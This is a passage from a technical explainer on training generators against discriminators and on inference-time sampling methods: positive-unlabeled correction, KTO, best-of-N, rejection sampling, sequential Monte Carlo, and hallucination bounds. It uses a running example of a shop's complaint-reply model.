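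On that task, swapping instructions worked much better than removing the false negatives, so cleaner labels can't be the whole explanation. Swapping probably also trains the discriminator to compare the behaviour with the instruction. With all 250,000 demonstrations, the differences on this task were much smaller: 94.9% with all attempts as negatives, 97.4% with the successes removed and 99.3% with swapped instructions.

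The shop could create a negative example by pairing the model's reply to the teapot letter with a complaint about late delivery. The discriminator would learn whether a reply fits its letter, but not whether it is tactful, because a curt reply to the right letter would never appear as a negative. A bland apology that suits almost any complaint would still be wrongly labelled negative, so the remedy works best when an output that succeeds at one task would fail at another.

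### Generated outputs as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's behaviour as a mixture of successes and failures. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from known positives and such a mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of generated outputs that are good, and assume that the good ones follow the approved distribution $p$. Any average over the model's distribution $q$ is then $\eta$ times the average over $p$ plus $1-\eta$ times the average over the bad outputs. For the cost of classing an output as bad, $-\log(1-D)$, this gives

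$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log(1-D)]$$

The right-hand side needs no examples that anyone has labelled bad. The corrected loss is

$$L(D) = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

The true loss can't be negative, but the estimate inside the brackets can become negative when a large network memorises the approved examples. The maximum prevents training from reducing the loss this way. In practice, Xu and Denil let the estimate go slightly below zero, since small batches make it noisy, and reverse that part of the update if it falls further.

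Suppose the model writes vouchers 40% of the time and the other three replies in the approved proportions, giving (0.3, 0.18, 0.12, 0.4). The ordinary discriminator scores each good reply 0.625. The corrected discriminator, whose ideal score is $\eta p/q$ when the assumptions hold, scores each of them 1 if $\eta$ is 0.6. Both score the voucher zero. Because both scores rise with the density ratio $p/q$, the correction never reverses an ideal discriminator's ranking of two replies. A good reply that is missing from the approved file still scores zero after the correction. The main benefit of the correction must therefore come from how real networks behave with limited data.

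Xu and Denil's experiments fit this explanation. They trained simulated robots to walk, lift an object and stack one cube on another, using 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The discriminators received only camera images. The robots learned to walk with every method. In lifting, the corrected method came close to the expert and learned faster than ordinary adversarial imitation, even though both used randomly altered images to make memorising harder. In stacking, it performed best by a wide margin but fell short of the expert.

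They also tested the lifting discriminators on demonstrations kept out of training. The ordinary discriminator kept recognising its training demonstrations but classed more and more of the new ones as failures. The corrected one recognised both sets throughout. The ordinary discriminator had therefore learned to recognise particular recordings rather than successful lifting.

The same mathematics works with the roles reversed. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, because some of them are poor. A shop whose supervisor approves letters in a hurry might need this version too.

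### Estimating the share of good outputs

The correction depends on $\eta$, which is unknown. Xu and Denil chose it by trial and error and found that 0.5 worked best for lifting. The discriminator classed nearly everything as failure when $\eta$ was low and nearly everything as success when it was high. They note that $\eta$ should rise as the agent improves, but they kept it fixed. Choosing it by trial and error also requires some way to measure success, which the shop doesn't have.

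In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) use a first discriminator only to find the unlabelled behaviour least like the expert's, then train a second one with that behaviour as negatives. They set the assumed share of expert behaviour in the unlabelled data at 0.2 and report that their results hardly depended on it. But in their standard data, about one sixth of the unlabelled steps came from an expert and the rest from random behaviour, so the assumed share was nearly right and the bad examples were easy to spot.

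The share is hard to estimate from the data because the approved and generated outputs alone determine only the largest $\eta$ for which $\eta p$ never exceeds $q$. For the model at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0), that is one third, because requests for a photograph appear in 10% of its replies and 30% of the clerks' replies. Yet the supervisor would approve everything this model writes. The estimate fails because the model's good replies don't have the same mix as the clerks' replies, and there is little reason to expect them to.

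### Tests in 2026

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on language models. They consider users who copy answers they like. An uncopied answer may be bad, or the user may have liked it without copying it. They used three datasets with known ratings, simulated which answers users would copy, and trained reward models on the simulated data. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating.

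| Treatment of uncopied answers | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unlabelled, with the correction Xu and Denil used | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Unlabelled, also estimating who gives feedback | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The last method uses a second network to estimate how likely a user is to give feedback on each kind of answer. People may copy a useful fact but rarely copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it, so it is wrong to assume that users liked the same share of every kind of uncopied answer. When the team used the rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B to avoid harmful replies, the model scored 0.84 on the HarmBench safety test with uncopied answers treated as negatives and 0.93 with the full method. The simulated feedback follows the method's own assumption that users copy only what they like, so real logs would be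 a harder test.

A similar problem affects chest X-ray reports, where doctors often leave out findings that are visible in the image. In a small check reported in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found that the original reports omitted 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts that at least one of two radiologists saw. The team made pairs of generated reports that differed only in whether they mentioned a given finding. Ordinary DPO treats the version without the finding as better whenever the original report doesn't mention it, which teaches the model to leave findings out.

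The team hid between 10% and 30% of known findings in the training data. With ordinary DPO, the model reported fewer and fewer of the findings that were present. With the correction, it still reported 76–77% of them when 30% were hidden, without a matching rise in false alarms. However, the team had given the correction the true share of positives. On real omissions, the correction helped overall but not for enlarged hearts, where the omitted cases looked different from the reported ones, contrary to the method's assumption. The test on real omissions used only 500 images, too few for the team to claim a reliable gain on every measure.

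Both experiments support treating missing approval as unknown, but they use fixed data, so they don't show how well the correction works when a discriminator and a generator keep changing together, as in the shop's training loop. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) comes closer to that setting. It treats one answer from a stronger model as a certain positive and has the small model grade a group of its own candidates in repeated rounds. This avoids labelling every candidate negative, but the accuracy of the grades is limited by how well the small model can judge answers.

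### Asking people to reject outputs

The most direct remedy is for someone to read the outputs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, so the two kinds of output don't have to answer the same prompt. With $r = \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ and equal weights, the losses are

$$1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \;\text{ for an approved output}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \;\text{ for a rejected one}$$

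where $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training raises the probability of approved outputs and lowers that of rejected ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts this loss to language models that generate text by removing noise.

KTO needs few approved outputs. With Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of them and gave the rest more weight, and KTO still did better than DPO. They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B with only one labelled output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, but this difference is within the margin of error.

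The loss flattens when $r$ is far from $z_0$, so extreme examples have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this protects against wrong labels, at the risk of ignoring difficult examples that matter. However, it gives little protection when the reference model has just generated the wrongly labelled output, because $r$ and $z_0$ both start at zero, where the example has its greatest effect.

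The main drawback is the time this takes the supervisor, and her rejections, like comparisons, go out of date as the model changes. Reusing old comparisons saves time but can bring false negatives back, because a letter can lose to a better one and still be good enough to send. In many of the KTO experiments, the team reused comparisons by labelling the loser of each one undesirable, which it calls a naive assumption.

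### Scoring the model's own samples

Developers can also sort a model's outputs with an existing reward model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate 24 pictures for a prompt, score each one, and convert its score $s$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s - \bar s}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar s$ is the group's average, $Z$ sets the scale, and "clip" limits values to the range from $-1$ to 1. Each picture counts as positive with weight $r$ and as negative with weight $1-r$. *DiffusionART* (2026), a later method, defines the positive distribution as proportional to $r\,p_{\text{old}}$ and the negative one as proportional to $(1-r)\,p_{\text{old}}$. Moving towards the positive distribution changes the model in the same direction as moving away from the negative one.

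Both groups come from the same model, which avoids the discriminator's problem with marks of origin. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement in the prompt. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps. The starting score was unusually low because the team had switched off guidance; with guidance, the model scored 0.63 before this training. Without the negative part of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately. The team notes that language models, by contrast, still learn well when trained only on their best outputs.

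This method needs an existing reward model, so someone must already have collected preferences or written a program that checks the outputs. Any bias in the reward carries over into the labels. A below-average picture may also be acceptable, though lowering its probability in favour of a better one does less harm than lowering it just because the picture was generated. In a separate run that combined five rewards, the model's scores also rose on three reward models not used in training, which suggests that it learned more than the quirks of the five.

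### Using a fine-tuned model's outputs as positives

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, change the positive examples to remove many signs of where an output came from. They first fine-tune a model on the approved outputs, then train a discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's outputs from those of the same model before fine-tuning. The two versions' outputs are similar in much of their wording and format, so the differences between them should reflect what the model learned from the approved examples.

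They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness, with GPT-4's answers as the approved examples. For each prompt, they drew many replies from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Independent reward models scored this choice of positives and negatives higher than two alternatives that used GPT-4's answers directly as positives. With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected replies beat ordinary ones from the fine-tuned model in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. These replies did better on harmlessness than replies selected by a reward model trained on preference comparisons (42% wins to 23% losses), but worse on helpfulness (32% to 38%).

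The approach requires an extra round of fine-tuning, and its positives are no longer outputs that someone approved. With unlimited data, the discriminator's log ratio would equal $\log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{initial}})$, which is higher for outputs that fine-tuning made more common, whether they are good or bad. If fine-tuning on the clerks' letters made the shop's model kinder but also more long-winded, both changes would raise the score, and picking the highest-scoring reply could produce letters longer than any the clerks wrote.

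## Sampling from the set of preferred outputs

A discriminator or reward model only scores letters. Even if its scores were perfect, the shop's model would still have to write them. The supervisor can recognise a good letter in seconds, but writing one is harder. It is harder still to write good letters in the right proportions, with refunds and requests for photographs each appearing as often as they should.

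### Easy to check, hard to produce

Logic formulas show how wide this gap can be. The formula "(A or B) and (A or C)" contains three statements, A, B and C. Anyone can check an assignment of truth values to them by reading the formula once. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy it: the four where A is true, and the one where A is false and B and C are both true.

Suppose a program has to write a random solution one value at a time, as a language model writes tokens. If it makes A true or false with equal probability and then completes the assignment correctly, every output will satisfy the formula, but the solution with A false will appear half the time instead of a fifth of the time. For each solution to appear equally often, the program must make A true with probability 4/5, and to find that number it has to count the solutions with A true and those with A false.

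With 500 statements there are about $10^{150}$ assignments. Checking one is still quick, but no known method can quickly find a solution to every such formula that has one, let alone count all the solutions. The same gap affects text generators. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) points out that comparing the probabilities of two complete strings can be easy even when computing the probability of the next token is intractable.

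Writing complaint letters is easier than the task in this example, and a pretrained model already writes decent ones. The example only shows that there is probably no general method for turning every good score into a good generator.

### The reweighted distribution

Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the reply $y$, and $r(y)$ the reply's score. A natural target is the reweighted distribution

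$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

A large temperature $\beta$ keeps the target close to the model, while a small one concentrates it on the highest-scoring replies. If the score is the log of the density ratio and $\beta = 1$, the target is the approved distribution. A shop that only wants to exclude bad replies can replace the exponential with 1 for acceptable replies and 0 for all others.

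As in the derivation of SPIN, this distribution maximises the average score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out in 2022 and traces the formula to older work in information theory.

The difficulty is $Z$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ strings of 500 tokens to sum over. Comparing two finished letters doesn't require $Z$, because it cancels, but writing a letter from left to right requires similar sums. The correct next-token probabilities are

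$$\pi^*(y_j \mid y_{<j}) \;\propto\; q(y_j \mid y_{<j})\,V(y_{\le j}), \qquad V(y_{\le j}) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le j}\big]$$

Here $V$ is the value of a partial letter, an average over all the ways the model might finish it. In the logic example, it is the share of completions that satisfy the formula. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that an ordinary language model avoids sums over later tokens by learning next-token probabilities from data. But those are the probabilities under $q$, which don't include the effect of a new score.

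### Rejection sampling

One method samples from the reweighted distribution exactly without computing $Z$:

1. The model writes a complete reply $y$.
2. The program accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
3. If the program rejects the reply, the model starts again.

The drawback is that this can take many attempts. Suppose a letter has 500 tokens, and each token keeps it acceptable with probability 0.99 if the text before it is acceptable. The whole letter is acceptable with probability $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, or about 1 in 152. If the probability per token is 0.95, only about 1 letter in $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ is acceptable. At a thousand letters a second, the shop would wait more than four years on average for an acceptable one.

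With graded scores, the number of draws needed depends on how rare high-scoring replies are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this number can reach about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ when scores run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, which is about 22,000 for scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. But if a fifth of the model's replies already have the top score, five draws are enough on average.

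Checking each token as the model writes it would take far less computation. If each token has a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, redrawing only the bad tokens would take about 526 token draws for a 500-token letter. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can help: a target distribution can make each token at most twice as likely as the model does and still make some whole replies $2^H$ times as likely, where $H$ is the number of tokens. However, the token-by-token method is exact only if it weights each token by the true value $V$. Checking only whether a partial answer can still be completed leads to the error in the logic example, where one of five solutions turned up half the time.

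### Best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ replies, with $N$ fixed in advance, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If 1 letter in 152 is acceptable and the score reliably picks it out, 152 draws succeed 63% of the time and 456 draws succeed 95% of the time. If only 1 in $10^{11}$ is acceptable, no practical $N$ is large enough to make success likely.

The method rewards a reply's rank, not the size of its lead. Suppose no two replies have the same score, and let $v$ be the share of the model's replies that score below a given one. For a single draw, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $N v^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence from the original model is

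$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\,dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 1.8 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for a real model, whose replies are discrete and can repeat. Best-of-N also can't make any reply more than $N$ times as likely as it was.

A variant, soft best-of-N, comes closer to the reweighted distribution. It picks one of the $N$ replies at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes it as an approximate sampler from that distribution. Using the draws better can also reduce the number of model queries. In one experiment, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) matched best-of-N with a seventh as many queries, and rejection sampling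 with about a twelfth as many.

### Coverage

All these methods depend on coverage, the probability that the starting model already gives to the outputs one wants. Huang and colleagues measure it by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

where a larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the target is simply the model restricted to acceptable letters, $C$ is one divided by their total probability, so it is 152 for the letter with 0.99 per token.

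Poor coverage limits quality as well as speed. Developers usually fit a score on outputs the model often writes, so the score can be wrong on rare outputs while its average error stays small. If the acceptable letters make up 1/152 of the model's output, and the score is off by 0.12 on each of them but correct everywhere else, its mean squared error is only about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the target's by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the score's mean squared error.

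Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. One term in the bound on its shortfall shrinks roughly as $C/N$, because more draws are more likely to include a good reply. The other grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, because more draws also include more replies whose scores are too high. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each reply in proportion to $\max(0, r - \lambda)$ and computes the threshold $\lambda$ from a batch of samples. The weight grows linearly instead of exponentially, so sampling takes about $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws. The method's guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor and doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

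The new method's advantage was mostly small in their experiments. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per school mathematics question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the new method roughly preserved it. With the largest reward model, accuracy rose by 13.1% under best-of-N and 12.4% under the new method, a difference within the margin of error. They suspect the methods differed little because answers were either right or wrong, a case in which their theory also predicts that best-of-N does well.

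Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring success by numerical reward and a reward model's error by squared error. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so a true numerical reward may not exist, and multiplying the scores by ten changes the squared error. They instead measure success by win-rate, the share of comparisons a reply wins against an ordinary one, and error by how often the reward model scores the worse reply higher. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' method can be much worse. Too large an $N$ still does harm, which Sriraman and Block prevent with a different penalty on replies that the model rarely writes.

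The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Win-rate suits a supervisor who can only compare letters, but it ignores how bad the losses are. A method that writes a slightly better letter 99 times in 100 and an insulting one the other time has a win-rate of 99%. A shop that fears the insulting letter has reason to care about expected reward, even if it can measure that reward only roughly. Both analyses take the score's accuracy as given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) instead examines which rewards a developer can learn from a limited number of human comparisons.

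Ordinary training loss is a poor guide to coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's coverage profile as the probability that an output drawn from the data is at least $N$ times more likely under the data distribution than under the model. The paper proves that best-of-N succeeds if and only if this probability is small. Suppose the shop's model never writes one kind of reply that makes up 0.1% of the approved file. Its KL divergence from the file is infinite, yet best-of-N can fail only on that 0.1%. In the paper's experiment on finding paths through graphs, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success with many draws.

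### Markov chains

A sampler can also start with a complete reply and keep revising it. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program proposes a change and accepts it with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, replies appear in the target proportions. For text, it can cut the current letter at a random point and let the model rewrite everything after the cut. If the old and new letters have the same length, the acceptance probability simplifies to

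$$\min\big(1,\; e^{(r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}}))/\beta}\big)$$

The sampler always accepts an improvement in score. With $\beta = 0.1$, it accepts a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 about 14% of the time. Each step takes little computation because $Z$ cancels.

According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), the main drawback of Markov chain Monte Carlo methods is that the mixing time, the number of steps before the starting reply stops mattering, can be exponentially long. The paper's target distribution raises each reply's probability to a power $\alpha > 1$, which amounts to using the model's own log-probability as the score. To avoid bad starting points, its method samples from a series of intermediate distributions over progressively longer stretches of text. *PreSTO* (2026) reports that this approach can compete with GRPO on some tasks without further training.

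Early decisions are especially hard to revise. If a letter promises a voucher at token 10 of 500, a random cut falls early enough to change this only 2% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) therefore cuts more often where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

Changing one token at a time can be slower still. To turn a refund letter into a voucher letter, the sampler has to pass through letters that offer half of each. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) considers a group of texts in which every token that would lead out of the group scores at least $\Delta$ below the current token. At temperature $\tau$, the chance of leaving in one step is at most $|\mathcal{V}|\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. With 30,000 tokens and $\Delta/\tau = 30$, this bound is about 1 in 350 million. Experiments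 are needed to determine whether a particular model has such traps.

Learned samplers can fail too. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (2023) compares them with Markov chains on spin glasses, which are physical models of many interacting magnets. In one class of these models, Markov chains work in a range where diffusion and token-by-token generation fail, while the reverse is true in another class. *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (2022) found that Markov chains still fail on the hardest problems when a trained network assists them.

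### Extending many partial replies

Sequential Monte Carlo spends its effort while the replies are still unfinished. The program keeps $N$ partial replies, which the literature calls particles, and repeats three steps:

1. The model adds a token, or a block of tokens, to each partial reply.
2. A second network, a process reward model, estimates each one's value $V$, and the program weights the reply by the new estimate divided by the old one.
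3. The program draws $N$ replies from this group in proportion to their weights, so promising ones get copied and weak ones disappear.

The estimates are necessary because the true value is generally intractable, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes. Their errors can add up over a long reply. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, replies consist of the letters a and b, all replies should be equally likely, and the estimated value is slightly too high after every a. If it is 10% too high, a simple token-by-token sampler writes an a 52.4% of the time. Over 500 letters, this raises the expected number of a's from 250 to 262, an increase of more than one standard deviation.

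Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the distribution of replies from sequential Monte Carlo differs from the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}$$

in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. $C_{\text{act}}$ limits how much likelier the target can make a single step than the model does, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the error in the estimated values. With 500 steps, perfect estimates and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 takes 50 million particles. That is a worst case, and real experiments use far fewer. But even with perfect estimates, the number of particles has to grow at least with the square root of the length.

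With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo beat best-of-32 on most of the problems in Math500, a set of competition mathematics questions, but the theory didn't explain why. The proposed measures predicted sampling error well in a controlled task. On mathematics problems, however, less accurate value estimates often went with more correct answers. Sampling accurately from a target distribution is evidently a different goal from finding a correct answer, and someone who needs only one correct answer may not need to sample outputs in the proportions the target assigns.

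An overconfident process reward model can also cause all the particles to become copies of one that scored well early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) improves results with a method that keeps the particles varied and looks ahead before discarding any.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves through a tree of partial replies, sometimes adding a token and sometimes deleting the last one. They choose the probabilities of these moves so that, in the long run, complete replies appear in the target proportions even if the estimated values of partial replies are somewhat wrong. This helps when a mistake shows up in the estimates only after another token has been added, since the sampler can still go back and delete it. But sampling is slow, because the number of steps grows at least with the square of the reply's length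 and the steps must run one after another.

### Reinforcement learning as approximate sampling

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does its computation during training, changing the model until ordinary sampling comes close to the target, the reweighted distribution $\pi^*$. By the identity behind SPIN, the gap between a trained model $\pi$'s penalized reward and the best possible value measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$. Rohatgi and colleagues give this gap as $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

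The penalty for losing variety is small under this measure. If the trained model produces only a subset of replies that holds a tenth of the target's probability, and keeps the right proportions within it, it loses only $\beta \log 10$, which is 0.023 at $\beta = 0.01$. A small error in the score or a little noise in training can easily outweigh that. A model can therefore do almost perfectly on the training objective and still leave out most of the replies the supervisor would like.

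Reinforcement learning also can't reward a reply the model never writes. If 1 letter in 152 is acceptable and the model writes eight at a time, about 5% of the groups contain an acceptable one, so learning is slow. If only 1 in $10^{11}$ is acceptable, there is nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on approved letters can raise the rate from 1 in $10^{11}$ to 1 in 152 by raising the probability per token from 0.95 to 0.99. *The Coverage Principle* supports doing supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, since it proves that maximum likelihood tends to improve coverage faster than it reduces the KL divergence.

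### Learning with a validity oracle

The methods so far use a score. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) study a learner that can instead ask an oracle, which is a person or program, whether any given output is invalid. For formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, the oracle could be the compiler. The learner also has valid examples and must fit them as well as possible while almost never generating anything invalid.

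If the learner must choose its model from a fixed family, the number of questions can grow exponentially. In one of the paper's examples, every model in the family outputs 0 half the time and a second number, different for each model, the other half. Only one of these second numbers is valid, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them to find it. If the learner can use a model outside the family, it can choose one that always outputs 0, which is valid and fits data that consist only of zeros.

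The general algorithm works like this:

1. The learner fits the valid examples as well as it can with a model that gives no probability to any output it knows to be invalid.
2. It samples from this model and asks the oracle about each sample.
3. If all the samples are valid, it stops. Otherwise it adds the invalid ones to its list and returns to the first step.
4. If this goes on for too many rounds, it picks one of its past models at random and filters that model's outputs. It releases an output only if some later model could also produce it, and otherwise returns an output it knows to be valid.

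The filter works because the later models had to exclude the invalid samples found earlier, so an invalid output that is at all common in one round is unlikely to appear in later ones. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and the logarithm of the number of models in the family.

This loop resembles self-play, but its negatives are outputs that someone has judged invalid, so it creates no false negatives. However, the learner may keep giving the same safe reply, and the first step can be very hard to compute, though Hanneke and colleagues assume the learner can do it. The filter also relies on models that give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. Language models usually give every string at least a tiny probability, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, so a shop would need a cutoff instead.

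### Generation errors and classification errors

A good classifier need not give a good generator, as with logic formulas. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model that generates few errors can also tell valid outputs from errors. Under those conditions, a model will make mistakes if its training data don't allow a learner to classify well.

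Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid outputs and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. A test draws half its examples from the training distribution, which contains only valid outputs, and half uniformly from the errors. The model serves as the classifier: it counts an output as valid if it gives that output a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of examples it gets wrong, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

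$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures calibration. It compares the model with the training data only on the total probability of outputs above the threshold.

The proof covers both kinds of classification mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it generates such errors at least as often as a uniform draw would. If the classifier rejects valid outputs, the model gives each of them at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they get at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. When those outputs are common in the training data, a calibrated model must still put about as much total probability below the threshold as the data do, and the part not given to valid outputs can only go to errors.

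Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a learner guess a birthday it hasn't seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, the error rate should be about 20% or more, but correction terms lower this bound for smaller training sets. Even with perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is only 8% with a million training examples, rising to 18% with 100 million.

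For the shop, the bound applies to facts such as an order number or the price of a teapot. It is of little use for tact, because if there are as many acceptable letters as plausible bad ones, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound also assumes error-free training data, though Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to make the problem worse. Calibration is the assumption most open to dispute. They argue that maximum likelihood keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Training against generated outputs should have a similar effect, since a discriminator that sees the model's probabilities could use any difference in $\delta$ to tell generated outputs from approved ones. Matching the approved letters more closely in this respect therefore doesn't protect the shop from invented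 order numbers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are avoidable, although others have concluded that they are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It is badly calibrated in their sense, so the bound does not rule it out. Later training can move a language model in the same direction, but only if the scoring favours "I don't know" over guessing. Most of the popular tests they examined give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They propose that each question state a confidence level $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

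## Typical outputs and highest-scoring outputs

After training, the shop has a model that writes letters with probability $q(y)$ and a discriminator that gives each letter a score $D(y)$. It can get a letter out of them in three ways:

$$y_{\text{sample}} \sim q, \qquad y_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_y q(y), \qquad y_{\text{score}} = \arg\max_y D(y)$$

The first letter is an ordinary sample from the model. The second is the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The third has the highest score among all possible strings, including those the model would never produce.

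In the example with four replies, the untrained model's most probable reply is the voucher, at 0.4, while the plain refund has the highest score, at 0.714. An ordinary sample is neither of them 40% of the time. The differences are much larger for whole letters. Suppose the model ends its reply immediately once in a million times. A blank letter then has probability $10^{-6}$, while any particular reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has probability of about $10^{-30}$. The blank letter is likely the most probable output, yet the shop would almost never see it. Dividing the log-probability by the length removes the advantage of short letters, but it favours text in which every token is easy to predict, such as one word repeated up to the length limit.

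The highest-scoring letter can be odd in a different way. Suppose the clerks apologise more than the model does, and the discriminator adds the same amount to its score for each apology. This rule works well on the training letters, which have at most three apologies each, but the highest-scoring letter is a page containing only apologies.

### The most probable picture

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the most probable images under diffusion models. Many diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise after each denoising step. The team ran such a sampler normally up to some point, then looked for the most probable finished image that could follow from the half-finished one. Finding it exactly requires too much computation for real images, so they approximated it by continuing without the fresh noise, which gives the exact answer when the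 data follow a bell curve.

The resulting pictures were almost always more probable than ordinary samples, but they did not look like photographs. Switching methods while the picture was still very noisy gave blank images. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching late gave blurry pictures. On a collection of face photographs, the model's estimated probability had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in a picture, and blurring a picture made it more probable.

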